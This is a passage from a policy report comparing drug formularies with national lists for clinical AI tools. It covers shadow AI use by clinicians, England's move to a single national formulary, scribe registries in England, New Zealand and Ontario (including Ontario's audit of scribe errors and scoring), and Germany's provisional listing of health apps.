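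*Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026) compares unapproved AI to off-label prescribing, where doctors use a drug for a purpose the regulator hasn't approved. Clinicians do both because they think they can do better than the official options. But an off-label drug still comes from the pharmacy and appears in the patient's record, so the hospital can find out who received it if it causes harm, while a chatbot's advice may not be recorded anywhere.

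### How many clinicians use unapproved AI

Survey results differ widely, partly because the questions differ. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed British family doctors. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed everyone who cared for general inpatients at one US academic hospital that had not endorsed any AI tool for them; 77% replied. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells reference software to hospitals, polled clinicians and administrators. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* covers a smaller poll by a market research company.

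| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blease and colleagues, January 2025 | 1,005 UK family doctors | 25% had used generative AI in clinical practice |
| Bagla and colleagues, August–September 2025 | 54 clinicians at one US hospital | 67% used AI in clinical work |
| Wolters Kluwer, December 2025 | 518 clinicians and administrators | 17% had used an unauthorised tool |
| Becker's Hospital Review, December 2025 | 136 front-line staff | 58% had used a general AI tool for work in the past month |

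The 17% figure comes from BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026), which reports that another 40% had come across an unauthorised tool but not used it. According to Wolters Kluwer, one in ten had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care.

The Wolters Kluwer figure is probably too low, because people can report unauthorised use only if they know what their employer has authorised. In a 2026 survey reported by TechTarget, 21% of physicians and 36% of nurses knew of a published policy on generative AI where they worked. About half of those who did said the policy listed approved and unapproved tools. The British figure is probably too high, because 11% of the doctors said their employer had encouraged them to use generative AI, so some of that use was presumably allowed.

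Among the British doctors who used generative AI, 71% had used ChatGPT. At the US hospital, 52% of all respondents mainly used the medical chatbot OpenEvidence, and only 7% used ChatGPT. Most of the US users turned to AI for no more than a quarter of their work on any given task. All four surveys in the table date from 2025, and use has probably grown since.

Managers also report tools that nobody reviewed. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Imprivata, which found that nearly three-quarters of organisations at least sometimes deploy AI without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata sells access-control software, so it benefits from alarm about unapproved tools. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 health leaders had discovered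 an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. Governing staff with a list of products is even harder when they can build their own software.

### Blocking chatbots or offering a better one

Ontario's auditor recommends blocking unsafe AI websites, and notes that many banks, insurers and auditing firms already restrict their staff to approved tools. A block should stop people from pasting patients' details into a risky site on a hospital computer, but they could still use their own phones, and the hospital would then know even less about what they were doing. Doctors who couldn't get one antibiotic switched to another, and staff who can't use one chatbot may do the same.

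Little evidence shows that bans reduce use. In a survey of British doctors, those whose employers had banned generative AI were more likely to use it than those whose employers had not. But only 35 doctors reported a ban, and the survey can't show that bans increase use. Employers may have imposed them because staff were already using chatbots, or doctors who use chatbots may be more likely to notice the rules.

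The reasons clinicians use unapproved tools support offering them a good approved one. Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed written answers from a survey of 357 doctors in late 2023 and early 2024. The doctors used unauthorised AI for second opinions, paperwork and keeping up with research, and said it made up for gaps in their hospitals' systems. Petersson and Holmén conclude that hospitals shouldn't rely on prohibition alone. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, half of respondents wanted faster ways of working.

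But Ontario did offer an approved tool, Copilot Chat, and hardly anyone used it. The government never analysed why. The tool may have been worse than its rivals, or staff may not have known about it. The US hospital is a more hopeful example, because most of its AI users had chosen a medical tool over ChatGPT without being told to. This suggests that clinicians will use a specialised product if it suits their work, though a survey of 54 people can't show how many would give up other chatbots for it.

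No study has compared the two approaches directly. For antibiotics, restricting drugs and helping doctors prescribe well each improved practice, which is a reason to try both for AI. The order probably matters, because staff may turn to their phones if a hospital blocks a site without offering a good alternative. A hospital should therefore offer a tool that its clinicians have tried and like, then block the riskiest sites on its own computers. It should also measure what share of use goes to the approved tool, as Ontario did, and find out why if the share is low.

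## National drug lists and local decisions

If one national body decided which AI tools were worth using, each hospital would not have to decide for itself. In England, NICE has long made such decisions for drugs, but local committees keep their own formularies, so doctors in neighbouring areas can work under different rules. The government is now trying to replace the local formularies with a single list.

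### From a NICE recommendation to a local list

When NICE recommends a drug in a technology appraisal, local commissioners must make funding available within three months. According to NICE, this legal duty comes from directions the health secretary issued in 2010. The commissioners are now 26 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for health care in their areas. Some drugs have a shorter deadline. *New medicines need workable pathways towards delivery, not just formulary approval* (Marshall, 2026) gives it as 30 days for drugs in an early-access scheme.

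A 2011 government report also called for local formularies to list NICE-recommended drugs automatically within 90 days, where clinically appropriate. This deadline began as a policy, although the duty to fund the drugs is law.

Neither rule obliges a doctor to prescribe the drug. NICE explains that if it recommends a drug "as an option", the NHS must have it available for patients whose doctors think it is the right treatment. NICE often recommends several drugs for the same condition. A local committee of hospital doctors, GPs and pharmacists then decides which to try first and who may start it.

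Local decisions about dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure, differ between areas. In Bath, Swindon and Wiltshire it has "green" status, so a GP can start it, according to BSW Together's *Dapagliflozin and empagliflozin in HF guidance June 2026* (2026). It is also the first choice there, ahead of a similar drug, empagliflozin. In South West London both drugs are "amber 1", so a GP needs advice from a heart failure specialist before starting either, according to South West London ICB's *Sodium Glucose Co Transporter 2 Inhibitors SGLT2i for Management of Heart Failure*.

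The drug and the trials are the same in both places. South West London's document is older and follows the wording of NICE's appraisals, so the areas may differ partly because they revised their rules at different times. A patient in one area can start treatment at a GP appointment, but in the other has to wait for a specialist's advice.

### How much the local lists differ

In July 2022, England and Wales had 74 local formularies. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) in women of reproductive age* (Lovegrove, Maidwell-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined the advice in each on SSRIs, a common group of antidepressants that carry small but serious risks in pregnancy. Seventeen gave their own advice for pregnant women. Some recommended fluoxetine as the first choice, while seven advised against using it at all.

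Pregnant women in neighbouring counties respond to fluoxetine in the same way, so local needs can't explain this disagreement. Many lists were also poorly maintained. Only 19 of the 74 showed when they were last updated, and one of those dated from June 2012. Just 11 linked to the regulator's warning about birth defects. On this evidence, most local formularies had not responded quickly to new safety concerns, though their supporters argue that they can. The review covered only one group of drugs, however, and doctors may have found the warnings elsewhere.

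Most areas use colours or similar labels on their lists to show who may prescribe a drug, but the labels differ between areas. NHS England's *Fairer, faster access to medicines for NHS patients* reports at least 51 different categories across the country. A GP who moves to a new area, or a hospital that treats patients from several areas, has to learn what the local labels mean.

Many local lists are also slow to add drugs. *Hidden figures* (Westaway, 2026) analysed 141 NICE appraisals published between January 2024 and January 2026. On average, 20% of formularies had listed a recommended drug after 30 days and 27% after 90. Excluding cancer drugs, 60% of formularies still had not listed a recommended drug after a year. Local restrictions beyond NICE's own applied to 13% of listings.

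Westaway runs ValueBase, the company that compiled the data. The article encourages drug companies to track local decisions, so ValueBase gains if the problem looks large. The figures also overstate the delay, because some formularies have no reason to list some drugs. A list for family doctors, for example, doesn't need a cancer drug that only hospitals give. But 46% of specialist lists had not added cancer drugs after a year either.

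About three-quarters of the formularies that met the 90-day deadline had listed the drug within the first 30 days. It seems likely that some areas list NICE's choices almost automatically, while others are waiting for more than a committee meeting and completed forms. If those were the only causes of delay, many more formularies should have listed the drug in the second and third months. Westaway suggests several other causes, including staff shortages, competing priorities and a lack of diagnostic capacity.

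### The Single National Formulary

In its ten-year plan for the NHS, published in July 2025, the government promised a single national formulary for medicines within two years. A new oversight board would rank drugs by clinical and cost effectiveness. GPs could still choose others as long as they followed NICE guidance, according to Pulse's *GP to prescribe in line with single national formulary within two years*. A health minister told Parliament that month that the new formulary would replace each area's own decision-making process, as Parallel Parliament's *Drugs* (2025) records.

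The timetable has since lengthened. The dates below come from NHS England and from The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS to start testing prototype of single national formulary in June* (2026).

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | Testing of a prototype begins |
| December 2026 | Half of the 26 boards adopt common categories; NHS England issues final guidance |
| July 2027 | The other boards adopt the categories; the first digital product appears, covering 8 to 12 areas of medicine |
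| Late 2027 to mid-2030 | The formulary expands to more drugs, and to medical technology by 2030 |

The first four areas are chronic heart failure, type 2 diabetes in adults, eye disease and asthma. NHS England chose them because they affect many patients and because access to new treatments is complicated or uneven. It plans to build the formulary into the software that doctors use to prescribe, and a national committee will oversee its recommendations.

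So far, the main change is in the labels. In Humber and North Yorkshire, one of the first areas to switch, "green" becomes "all settings" and "red" becomes "specialist only". Laura Angus, the area's chief pharmacy officer, says each drug's classification is staying the same for now (Barham, 2026, *Progress with England's Single National Formulary after a year*). Common labels will make the lists easier to read and compare, but they won't help a patient whose local list still requires a specialist's advice.

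NHS England told Barham, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it was still developing measures of the formulary's success. It will need to record how quickly patients now get new drugs, before the formulary starts to influence prescribing, or it will have nothing to compare the results with.

### The case for and against a single list

The main reason for having a single national list is that patients in different places get different treatment. NHS England cites variation of more than 50% in the uptake of treatments for common conditions such as diabetes. Some of this variation could have causes other than local lists, such as differences in how many people are ill or how easily they can see a doctor.

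Local committees also repeat a lot of work. NICE published about 70 appraisals a year during the period Westaway studied. If the committees for all 74 formularies that Lovegrove and colleagues counted had considered every appraisal, they would have made nearly 5,200 decisions a year about drugs NICE had already assessed. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *How will a single national formulary change medicines provision?*, Jonathan Silcock, a pharmacy academic at the University of Bradford, says local experts could instead spend time checking how well treatments work in practice.

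Critics reply that a national formulary would itself duplicate NICE's work. Barham reports that Sonali Sanghvi, Andrew Barron and John Minshull, who work in the NHS and on formularies, made this argument in an editorial for the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin*. They conclude that a single formulary could become a distraction, and would rather repair the existing local lists, better measure the use of new drugs and set aside money for them.

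If the national formulary only restates which drugs NICE has approved, the editorial is right that it repeats NICE's work. But NICE mostly decides whether each drug is worth funding, and leaves local committees to rank the ones it recommends. A national ranking would be new, and it could settle disagreements such as the one over fluoxetine.

The proposal to repair local lists is less convincing, because the government called for automatic listing within 90 days in 2011 and most formularies still don't manage it. But if the delay comes from a shortage of money or clinics, a national list won't fix it either. Ewan Maule, medicines director for the North East and North Cumbria board, supports a single formulary but warns that it can't reduce variation on its own, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Single national formulary pilot sites announced* (2026). The boards were also told in March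 2025 to halve their running costs and headcount. Krol (2026), in *Short-term savings, long-term costs*, reports that the cuts are falling hardest on pharmacists in local medicines teams, who would put a national list into practice.

But Olivier Picard, who chairs the National Pharmacy Association, fears that a single list will worsen shortages and keep new products out. If every doctor in England prescribes the same brand and the factory stops making it, the whole country runs short. Maule thinks the risk depends on how detailed the list is, because a formulary that names brands and doses narrows supply far more than one that names only suitable drugs.

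Martin Bradley, a former formulary pharmacist at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, asks what will happen to hospitals that offer treatments most others don't. A national committee might make them stop, or it might never review those treatments, which would leave existing differences in place. Bradley also expects clinicians to lose their way to request a particular treatment. A single list therefore needs a way to handle local proposals as well as exceptions.

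The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry supports the formulary on condition that it speeds up the use of new drugs. It wants the formulary to remove duplicate local rules without restricting doctors' choice or focusing on containing costs, and would abandon it if it can't significantly improve the uptake of drugs that NICE recommends (ABPI, 2026). Manufacturers understandably want uptake to be the main test, because they profit from wider use. A health service should also check whether patients get better and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

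### How the Veterans Affairs formulary handles local judgement

Scotland is moving towards larger drug lists, but not to a single national one. NHS Scotland's *Heart failure* (2026) records that a regional formulary chapter launched in May 2026. The VA, the US health system for veterans, contrasts more sharply with England because it already runs one national formulary.

NICE and VA leave room for local judgement at different stages. NICE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that it recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, and local committees then narrow the choice. VA does most of the narrowing nationally, but doctors can request unlisted drugs for a particular patient.

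Nearly all the drugs VA dispensed in 2009 were on its national list, so doctors seldom needed an exception. That is encouraging for a national list, but it doesn't show whether veterans got drugs faster or more fairly than they would have under separate local lists. Exceptions were also rare partly because some doctors under a closed formulary choose a listed drug to avoid making a request.

But each hospital's pharmacists judge requests for exceptions, and approval rates vary widely, so two veterans with the same illness can still get different answers. A single list can move local variation from the formulary to the exceptions, where it is harder to see. England could guard against this by publishing how many requests each area approves and how long decisions take.

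### Good and bad reasons to override a national AI list

England is starting to extend its drug arrangements to AI through NICE's National HealthTech Access Programme, which has guaranteed funding. The programme's AI tools for prostate and breast cancer examine images of tissue samples, mark suspicious areas and grade tumours for a pathologist to check, according to Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026). Ministers have also referred AI for chest X-rays to NICE, subject to further evidence.

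Hospitals will therefore need to know which parts of a national decision they may reasonably revisit. They gain little by repeating work that a national body can do once, such as reading the trials, checking a vendor's security documents or naming risk levels. Doing it nationally would probably save more effort for AI than for drugs, because many small hospitals can't audit an algorithm themselves.

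Different patients are a sound reason for a local override, and a stronger one for software than for drugs. A doctor can usually prescribe something else for an unusual patient, so the area doesn't need a separate drug list. But the mix of patients and the way staff keep records affect how often a risk score's alerts are right for all patients. A hospital might reasonably refuse the updated Epic sepsis model if it raises far more false alarms there, as it did at Michigan, even though it works better elsewhere.

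Hospitals can also lack the staff or services to use a product safely, as already happens with drugs. Westaway describes a local formulary that openly departs from NICE's advice on an obesity drug by limiting it to specialist weight clinics and high-risk patients. Where an area has no service to monitor these patients, the restriction may protect them, but it can also be a convenient way to save money. A board that cites lack of capacity should explain how it is building that capacity and set a date to reconsider.

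Hospitals need more infrastructure and staff time to use AI tools than to use most drugs. A laboratory can't use a tool that reads tissue samples unless it can turn its slides into digital images. Other tools have to connect to the hospital's records or scanners, and an alert helps only if somebody is free to respond. Hardian Health's *NICE's evolving HealthTech approach* similarly argues that guaranteed funding removes the main financial barrier but does not ensure adoption.

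Cost also justifies local differences more for AI than for drugs, at least where every hospital pays the same flat fee regardless of size.

Hospitals can build their own AI tools, which they rarely do with drugs. Bradley's question about unusual treatments therefore applies to many teaching hospitals that run their own models. If a national list covered only commercial products, a hospital might have to replace a model trained on its own patients with one that suits them less well. The hospital should be able to keep its model if it can show that the model does at least as well as the listed one on the same patients.

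Shortages are less of a worry for software, since a supplier can make another copy at almost no cost. But if a national list favoured one AI tool, a faulty update could affect every hospital on the same day, whereas a bad batch of tablets reaches only some of them. This risk is a reason to list more than one product nationally, but it doesn't justify each hospital choosing its own.

Local preference is a poor reason to override a national list. Clinicians may like a familiar product or a helpful sales representative, but neither is evidence that patients would do better. Nor is a general claim that "our patients are different". A hospital should have to justify an override with a specific local fact, such as its rate of false alerts, the equipment it lacks or the number of eligible patients.

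Experience with drugs suggests that AI tools will spread slowly and unevenly even when their funding is guaranteed. They will probably spread more slowly than drugs, because a committee can list a drug by changing a database entry, but a hospital has to install and test software. These are inferences, as NICE's recommendations on AI for prostate cancer are still in draft. If the NHS records when each hospital first uses a tool and the reason for any delay, it can tell whether hospitals are solving real local problems or repeating NICE's work.

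## National lists of AI scribes and health apps

England, New Zealand and the Canadian province of Ontario keep lists of AI scribes, and Germany keeps a list of health apps that doctors can prescribe. Each list is somewhat like a formulary because a public body decides which products go on it. The lists differ mainly in how closely anyone checks that a product works before it is listed.

### England's registry of scribe suppliers

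NHS England opened a registry of AI scribe suppliers with 19 companies on 16 January 2026, and said NHS organisations should "take advantage" of it (NHS England, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026). By 8 October, the registry listed 30 companies (NHS England, *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*).

NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) requires a supplier to register its scribe with the UK's device regulator as a class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, and to complete an NHS checklist on digital technology. The supplier must also show that the scribe has benefited an NHS service, though a case study is enough. It must send in documents on prices, accuracy, bias and how it will watch for safety problems, and record a video of up to three minutes for each thing the scribe can do.

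A procurement team reviews each application within two weeks. It looks for missing documents and comments on the videos, and a supplier that falls short can apply again. NHS England calls these "preliminary completion checks" in *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* and states that it doesn't endorse any of the suppliers. The published process doesn't include testing each scribe on the same consultation. Registration as a class I device adds little assurance, because makers of most such devices declare for themselves that they meet the rules.

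Local organisations therefore still have most of the work to do. NHS England says, "All assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation." A hospital has to judge whether a scribe is accurate and safe enough, connect it to the hospital's records and run its own purchase. The registry saves some effort because the hospital can get every supplier's documents from one place, but those documents need the same caution as a drug company's dossier.

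The main evidence NHS England cites for scribes comes from a study at nine London sites, covering more than 17,000 patient encounters. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. But NHS England describes this as a study of one scribe, and the registry has 30 suppliers. A drug committee would not list every drug in a class just because one had done well, unless it had reason to think the others worked equally well.

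NHS planning rules require organisations to introduce scribes "at pace", but in January 2026 NHS England had not yet published its planned guidance on evaluating and monitoring them, or its templates for business cases and risk assessments. These were planned for 2026 and 2027, so an early adopter had to write its own.

The Midlands arm of NHS England chose a single supplier, Heidi, for 15 hospital and community trusts and 1,239 GP practices (Robinson, 2026, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*). Dudley's hospital trust had already tried the technology. Its chief information officer, Ravinder Sahota, says the trust built the safety case, business case and evidence base so that others "would not have to start from scratch". A shared list should prevent such duplication, but here the region prevented it by going well beyond the national registry.

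In the Midlands trials, a rheumatology service cut its backlog of letters from six months to 14 days, and an emergency care unit cut documentation time by 80%. These figures come from individual services, and Robinson reports no comparison between Heidi and the other scribes. The results suggest that a scribe can help, but they don't show whether the region picked the best one.

### New Zealand's expert group

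New Zealand has experts review a tool before it is listed. Participants at a workshop there in April 2024 already favoured regulating AI products "like a Pharmac Model", according to PMCSA's *AI in Healthcare Workshop* (2024). Pharmac is the agency that decides which medicines the country pays for.

An advisory group within Health New Zealand reviews proposed tools. According to Health New Zealand's *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group*, it meets monthly and has 19 members, including doctors, lawyers, ethicists, data scientists and specialists in Māori health. Anyone proposing a tool needs the support of a Health New Zealand employee. The group aims for consensus, which it defines as agreement by at least half of the members present.

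The New Zealand group's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter in one way than those of UCSF's drug committee, which lets conflicted members join the discussion. A member of the New Zealand group who declares an interest doesn't receive the papers on that item before the meeting, and the group then decides how to manage the conflict.

The group also asks harder questions than England's registry does. On Health New Zealand's *AI Proposal* form, applicants explain how they have tested the tool, on what data and with what results. They also state how they will test it with Māori, Pacific and disabled people, whether it needs further validation on the health service's own data, and who will monitor it. This is close to what goes into a drug monograph. But the form sets no minimum standard of accuracy, and for several questions applicants who have no results yet can give a plan instead.

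Endorsement is also only one step, because the group passes its advice to the bodies that make the decision, such as those responsible for data or funding. Staff who want to use an endorsed scribe must then follow their local process for buying new systems, according to *Two AI medical scribes endorsed by Health NZ* (McBeth, 2025).

The health minister, Simeon Brown, had asked for scribes to be endorsed. In April 2025 the group's chair, Robyn Whittaker, and a senior colleague replied with *Ambient Scribes* (Whittaker and Hopley, 2025), a briefing on how the reviews would work. They warned that adopting scribes without safeguards could endanger patients' privacy, public trust and fair procurement, and leave the health service dependent on a vendor. They argued that a central review would avoid duplicated work, help smaller services and give Health New Zealand more bargaining power on prices.

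By July 2025 the group had endorsed two scribes, Heidi and iMedX. Health New Zealand now lists four as endorsed: Heidi's enterprise version, iMedX, T-Pro and IntelliTek. The last three are endorsed only once they complete all the privacy, security and contract checks, a condition that a clinician could easily miss.

Heidi spread quickly after a trial, reported by eHealthNews.nz, in which ten clinicians used it for two months in the Hawke's Bay emergency department. Doctors using the scribe saw an average of one extra patient per shift, and Health New Zealand bought 1,000 licences because of this, as the minister announced in Scoop's *AI Scribe To Speed Up Emergency Care For Patients*. By April 2026 Heidi was in every emergency department in the country, with 1,250 users and another 1,000 licences to come for mental health teams.

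A trial with ten clinicians can show whether doctors like a tool and whether it speeds them up. It is too small to reveal an error that happens once in several thousand consultations, or to show how the tool performs in a long conversation about a patient's mental health.

Health New Zealand looked for a wider choice only after this, in April 2026, when it invited bids for a panel of approved suppliers "rather than procuring a single mandated solution" (Health New Zealand, *AI Ambient Scribes Open Panel*, 2026). It expected contracts to start in July (McBeth, *National panel for AI scribe suppliers to be established*, 2026). A drug committee would normally compare the drugs in a class before choosing one for every hospital. The early rollout may still have been worthwhile if it saved doctors a year of typing, but any new supplier now has to compete with a product that 1,250 clinicians already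 know.

### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Ontario gave every bidder the same test, and the results are public because the province's auditor examined the process. Supply Ontario, the government's purchasing agency, set up the list of approved AI scribes with the health ministry and two health organisations, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. The list took effect in April 2025 for three years. Clinics and hospitals don't have to use it and can buy scribes that aren't on it. The auditor studied the 20 vendors approved at the time, and Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* now lists 29.

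Bidders first declared that their scribes met the mandatory requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them on a range of criteria. As part of the scoring, it sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each bidder ran the recordings through its scribe and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health compared the notes with what the doctor and patient had said.

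All 20 approved scribes made at least one kind of error, as the Auditor General of Ontario found from the evaluators' comments.

| Error in the notes | Scribes, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information | 9 |
| Missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one consultation | 17 |
| Missed such details in both consultations | 6 |

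Some of the invented details could have affected care. Some notes included "no masses found", or anxiety, when nobody in the recording had discussed either. Other notes included an invented referral for therapy or order for blood tests. The missing mental health details are a particular concern for New Zealand, which is extending Heidi to mental health teams, although the auditor did not say which scribe made each error.

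All 20 were approved anyway, because accuracy counted for very little. Bidders could score up to 530 points and needed 371 to get on the list.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
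| Note templates, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

No criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that got zero for accuracy, security and bias could still have scored 407 points, well above the pass mark. But a vendor with no presence in Ontario could have scored at most 371, so to pass it would have needed full marks on everything else, including the accuracy of its notes. A government may have good reasons to favour local companies, but the location of a company's headquarters is not evidence that its scribe records the right drug.

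The approved vendors also had their lowest average scores on the criteria that matter most for patients. They earned about 60% of the points for accuracy and for security, compared with 86% for presence in Ontario.

### Missing documents and Supply Ontario's reply

Supply Ontario relied heavily on vendors' own statements. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 had not submitted an independent security report or certificate, and five had not submitted assessments of threats and privacy risks. The rules let bidders give a date by which they would provide their security documents, and all 20 vendors declared that they kept the necessary paperwork. Supply Ontario nevertheless tells buyers that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". A clinic reading this would reasonably assume that every listed vendor had provided one.

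Other checks were similarly weak. Evaluators accepted vendors' statements that they kept data in Canada. They asked vendors to describe their bias controls but did not ask for test results, so nobody established whether the scribes worked equally well with different accents.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario doctors who use scribes, argue that the biggest failing was trusting vendors without independent verification, rather than the errors that made the headlines. They also mention that journalists caught one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who didn't exist.

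Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor General of Ontario's advice to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. It replied that the weights were appropriate once the mandatory first-stage requirements were included. This would be a reasonable defence if somebody had checked that vendors met those requirements, but the vendors had only declared that they did.

Supply Ontario accepted most of the other advice. It will set minimum scores in future AI purchases, though in its reply it gave only security and privacy as their purpose. It will also ask for the results of bias tests, and its scribe contracts already require a yearly security report. It was less definite on two points, saying it would "consider" live demonstrations and look into whether scribes can make doctors confirm that they have read each note. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the approved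 scribes did not have to enforce this.

The auditor cited England as a better example because the NHS tells hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices. England's rules are clearer, but they share Ontario's central weakness because makers can largely declare their own compliance.

### What two consultations can show

Two recordings were enough to show that errors were common among these scribes. Twelve of the 20 scribes produced a wrong drug name, which would almost never happen in two consultations if such an error were a one-in-a-thousand event. These errors appeared even though the test conditions favored the vendors, who ran the recordings out of the evaluators' sight. Vendors had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best version.

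The test can't measure how often scribes make mistakes in practice. Every vendor had the same recordings, so a single drug name that was hard to hear could account for all 12 mistakes. Real consultations may be harder, with interruptions and background noise, or easier if the evaluators chose tricky cases. Doctors may also correct errors in a draft before they reach the patient's record. And the vendors took the test before April 2025, so their current scribes may be much better.

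Nor can two recordings reliably tell a good scribe from a bad one. Suppose two scribes are equally poor, and each gets a drug wrong in a third of consultations. The chance that a given scribe gets through both recordings without a mistake is:

(2/3)² ≈ 44%

So nearly half the time, exactly one of the two would make a mistake and look worse than the other, purely by luck.

A clean result is not very reassuring either. If a scribe makes a serious error in a share p of consultations, the chance that n consultations contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often rule out an error rate if the observed result would happen less than 5% of the time at that rate. By this standard, two clean consultations rule out only rates above 78%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 clean consultations in a row.

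Ontario's evaluation was therefore valuable, although its test was much too small. The main problem was Supply Ontario's response, because even this test found errors that would worry any doctor. Supply Ontario could have asked for further testing, listed the scribes with restrictions, or told buyers what each one had got wrong. A drug committee would be expected to act after reading an equally worrying monograph.

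### Germany's directory of prescribable apps

Germany has the most demanding of the four lists. Since 2020 its drug and device regulator, BfArM, has kept a directory of health apps that the public insurers must pay for. Patients use the apps at home for problems such as anxiety, tinnitus and obesity. The apps don't have to use AI, so the directory is mainly useful as a test of how to list software.

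BfArM takes up to three months to assess an app's data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and whether it has a "positive healthcare effect". That can be a medical benefit or an improvement in how patients receive care. A maker that can't yet prove this may get a low-risk app listed provisionally. The maker then has 12 months, or at most 24, to produce the evidence, and otherwise BfArM should remove the app. Higher-risk apps need proof from the start.

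The evidence is usually strong by the standards of medical software. The makers of all permanently listed apps have submitted randomised trials, according to *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) by Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, an association of digital health companies. By contrast, manufacturers have reported randomised studies for very few of the AI devices on the FDA's list. However, patients in app trials usually know whether they are using the app, which can bias how they rate their symptoms.

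GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of Germany's public insurers, has counted what happened to every app listed by the end of 2025.

| Apps listed from 2020 to 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Listed permanently from the start | 14 |
| Listed provisionally, then permanently | 34 |
| Listed provisionally, then removed | 16 |
| Still listed provisionally | 10 |
| Total | 74 |

Of the 50 apps that had finished their provisional period, 34 (68%) were listed permanently, though about a fifth of these were listed for a narrower use than before. The share removed rose slightly, from 26% of 38 completed cases by February 2025 (*Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare*) to 32% by the end of the year. BfArM removed seven apps in 2025, the most in any year. By October 2026 the directory had 62 apps, 50 of them permanent, according to Mittelstand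 Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026).

BfArM is also starting to collect usage data. Since July 2026, makers have had to record how often and how long patients use their apps. BfArM will check that the figures are plausible and publish them once an app has at least 200 users in a quarter, according to Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026). Before the scheme began, both the insurers and the makers' associations called it too bureaucratic for what anyone would learn from it.

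### The price of waiting for evidence

Provisional listing gives patients earlier access to apps that turn out to work, but in Germany insurers also pay for apps that don't. Makers set their own price for the first year, and by the end of 2025 that price averaged €544. Insurers then negotiate a new price, which averaged €227 for three months' use across 40 apps. The most expensive app cost €2,077.40.

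Insurers pay the higher price while the evidence is weakest, when a buyer would normally expect a discount for the risk. GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that apps BfArM later removed cost insurers nearly €8 million in their first year, and the makers do not have to repay it. That is only about 2% of the €400 million that insurers had spent on apps by the end of 2025. Paying more than the negotiated price during the first year cost another €56 million, mostly for apps that stayed on the list.

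Makers have to repay the difference from the 13th month, but nine of them had reported insolvency by the end of 2025. Insurers could lose more than €25 million owed to them for removed apps.

Deadlines have also slipped. BfArM removed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, after 24 months because it had not shown a benefit. A court ordered it back onto the list while the case continued, and insurers kept paying €690 for it. Another ruling led to its removal in January 2026, after more than three years in total on the list. By then the maker had entered insolvency proceedings, and the insurers' claims against it exceeded €10 million.

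The insurers now want to abolish provisional listing and have negotiated prices apply from the first day. AOK-Bundesverband, which represents one large group of insurers, takes a similar view in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026) and also wants stricter proof of benefit. Insurers have an obvious interest in paying less. BVMed, which represents device makers, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and suggests that very high or unclear requirements may be part of the problem. Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung objects to planned discounts for apps that sell in large numbers because it says price should depend on benefit rather than volume.

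The figures support changing the prices more than ending provisional listing. Two-thirds of the apps were eventually shown to work, and without the provisional route their patients would have waited a year or more. If insurers paid a low price until the evidence arrived and topped it up afterwards for apps that succeeded, they would lose much less on the failures and wouldn't have to recover money from bankrupt companies. But a small company might run out of money before it finishes its trial.

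In England, NICE has a similar route called early value assessment, which lets hospitals use a promising technology while its developer gathers more evidence. In January 2025 NICE recommended four AI tools on these terms to help staff spot fractures on X-rays. The main difference is that German insurers have to fund a provisionally listed app, while an early value assessment doesn't oblige the NHS to fund anything. That protects the NHS from the kind of losses German insurers have had, but if few hospitals buy the tools, the evidence may take longer to arrive.

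Provisional listing may be harder to copy for tools that a whole hospital uses. When BfArM removes an app, doctors stop prescribing it and each patient's course soon runs out. Stopping is much harder for a hospital that has trained hundreds of doctors to use a scribe and connected the scribe to its records. A committee that lists a scribe provisionally should probably limit it to a few departments until the evidence is in. This is an inference from the German scheme, which hasn't covered such tools.

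### Which lists judge performance

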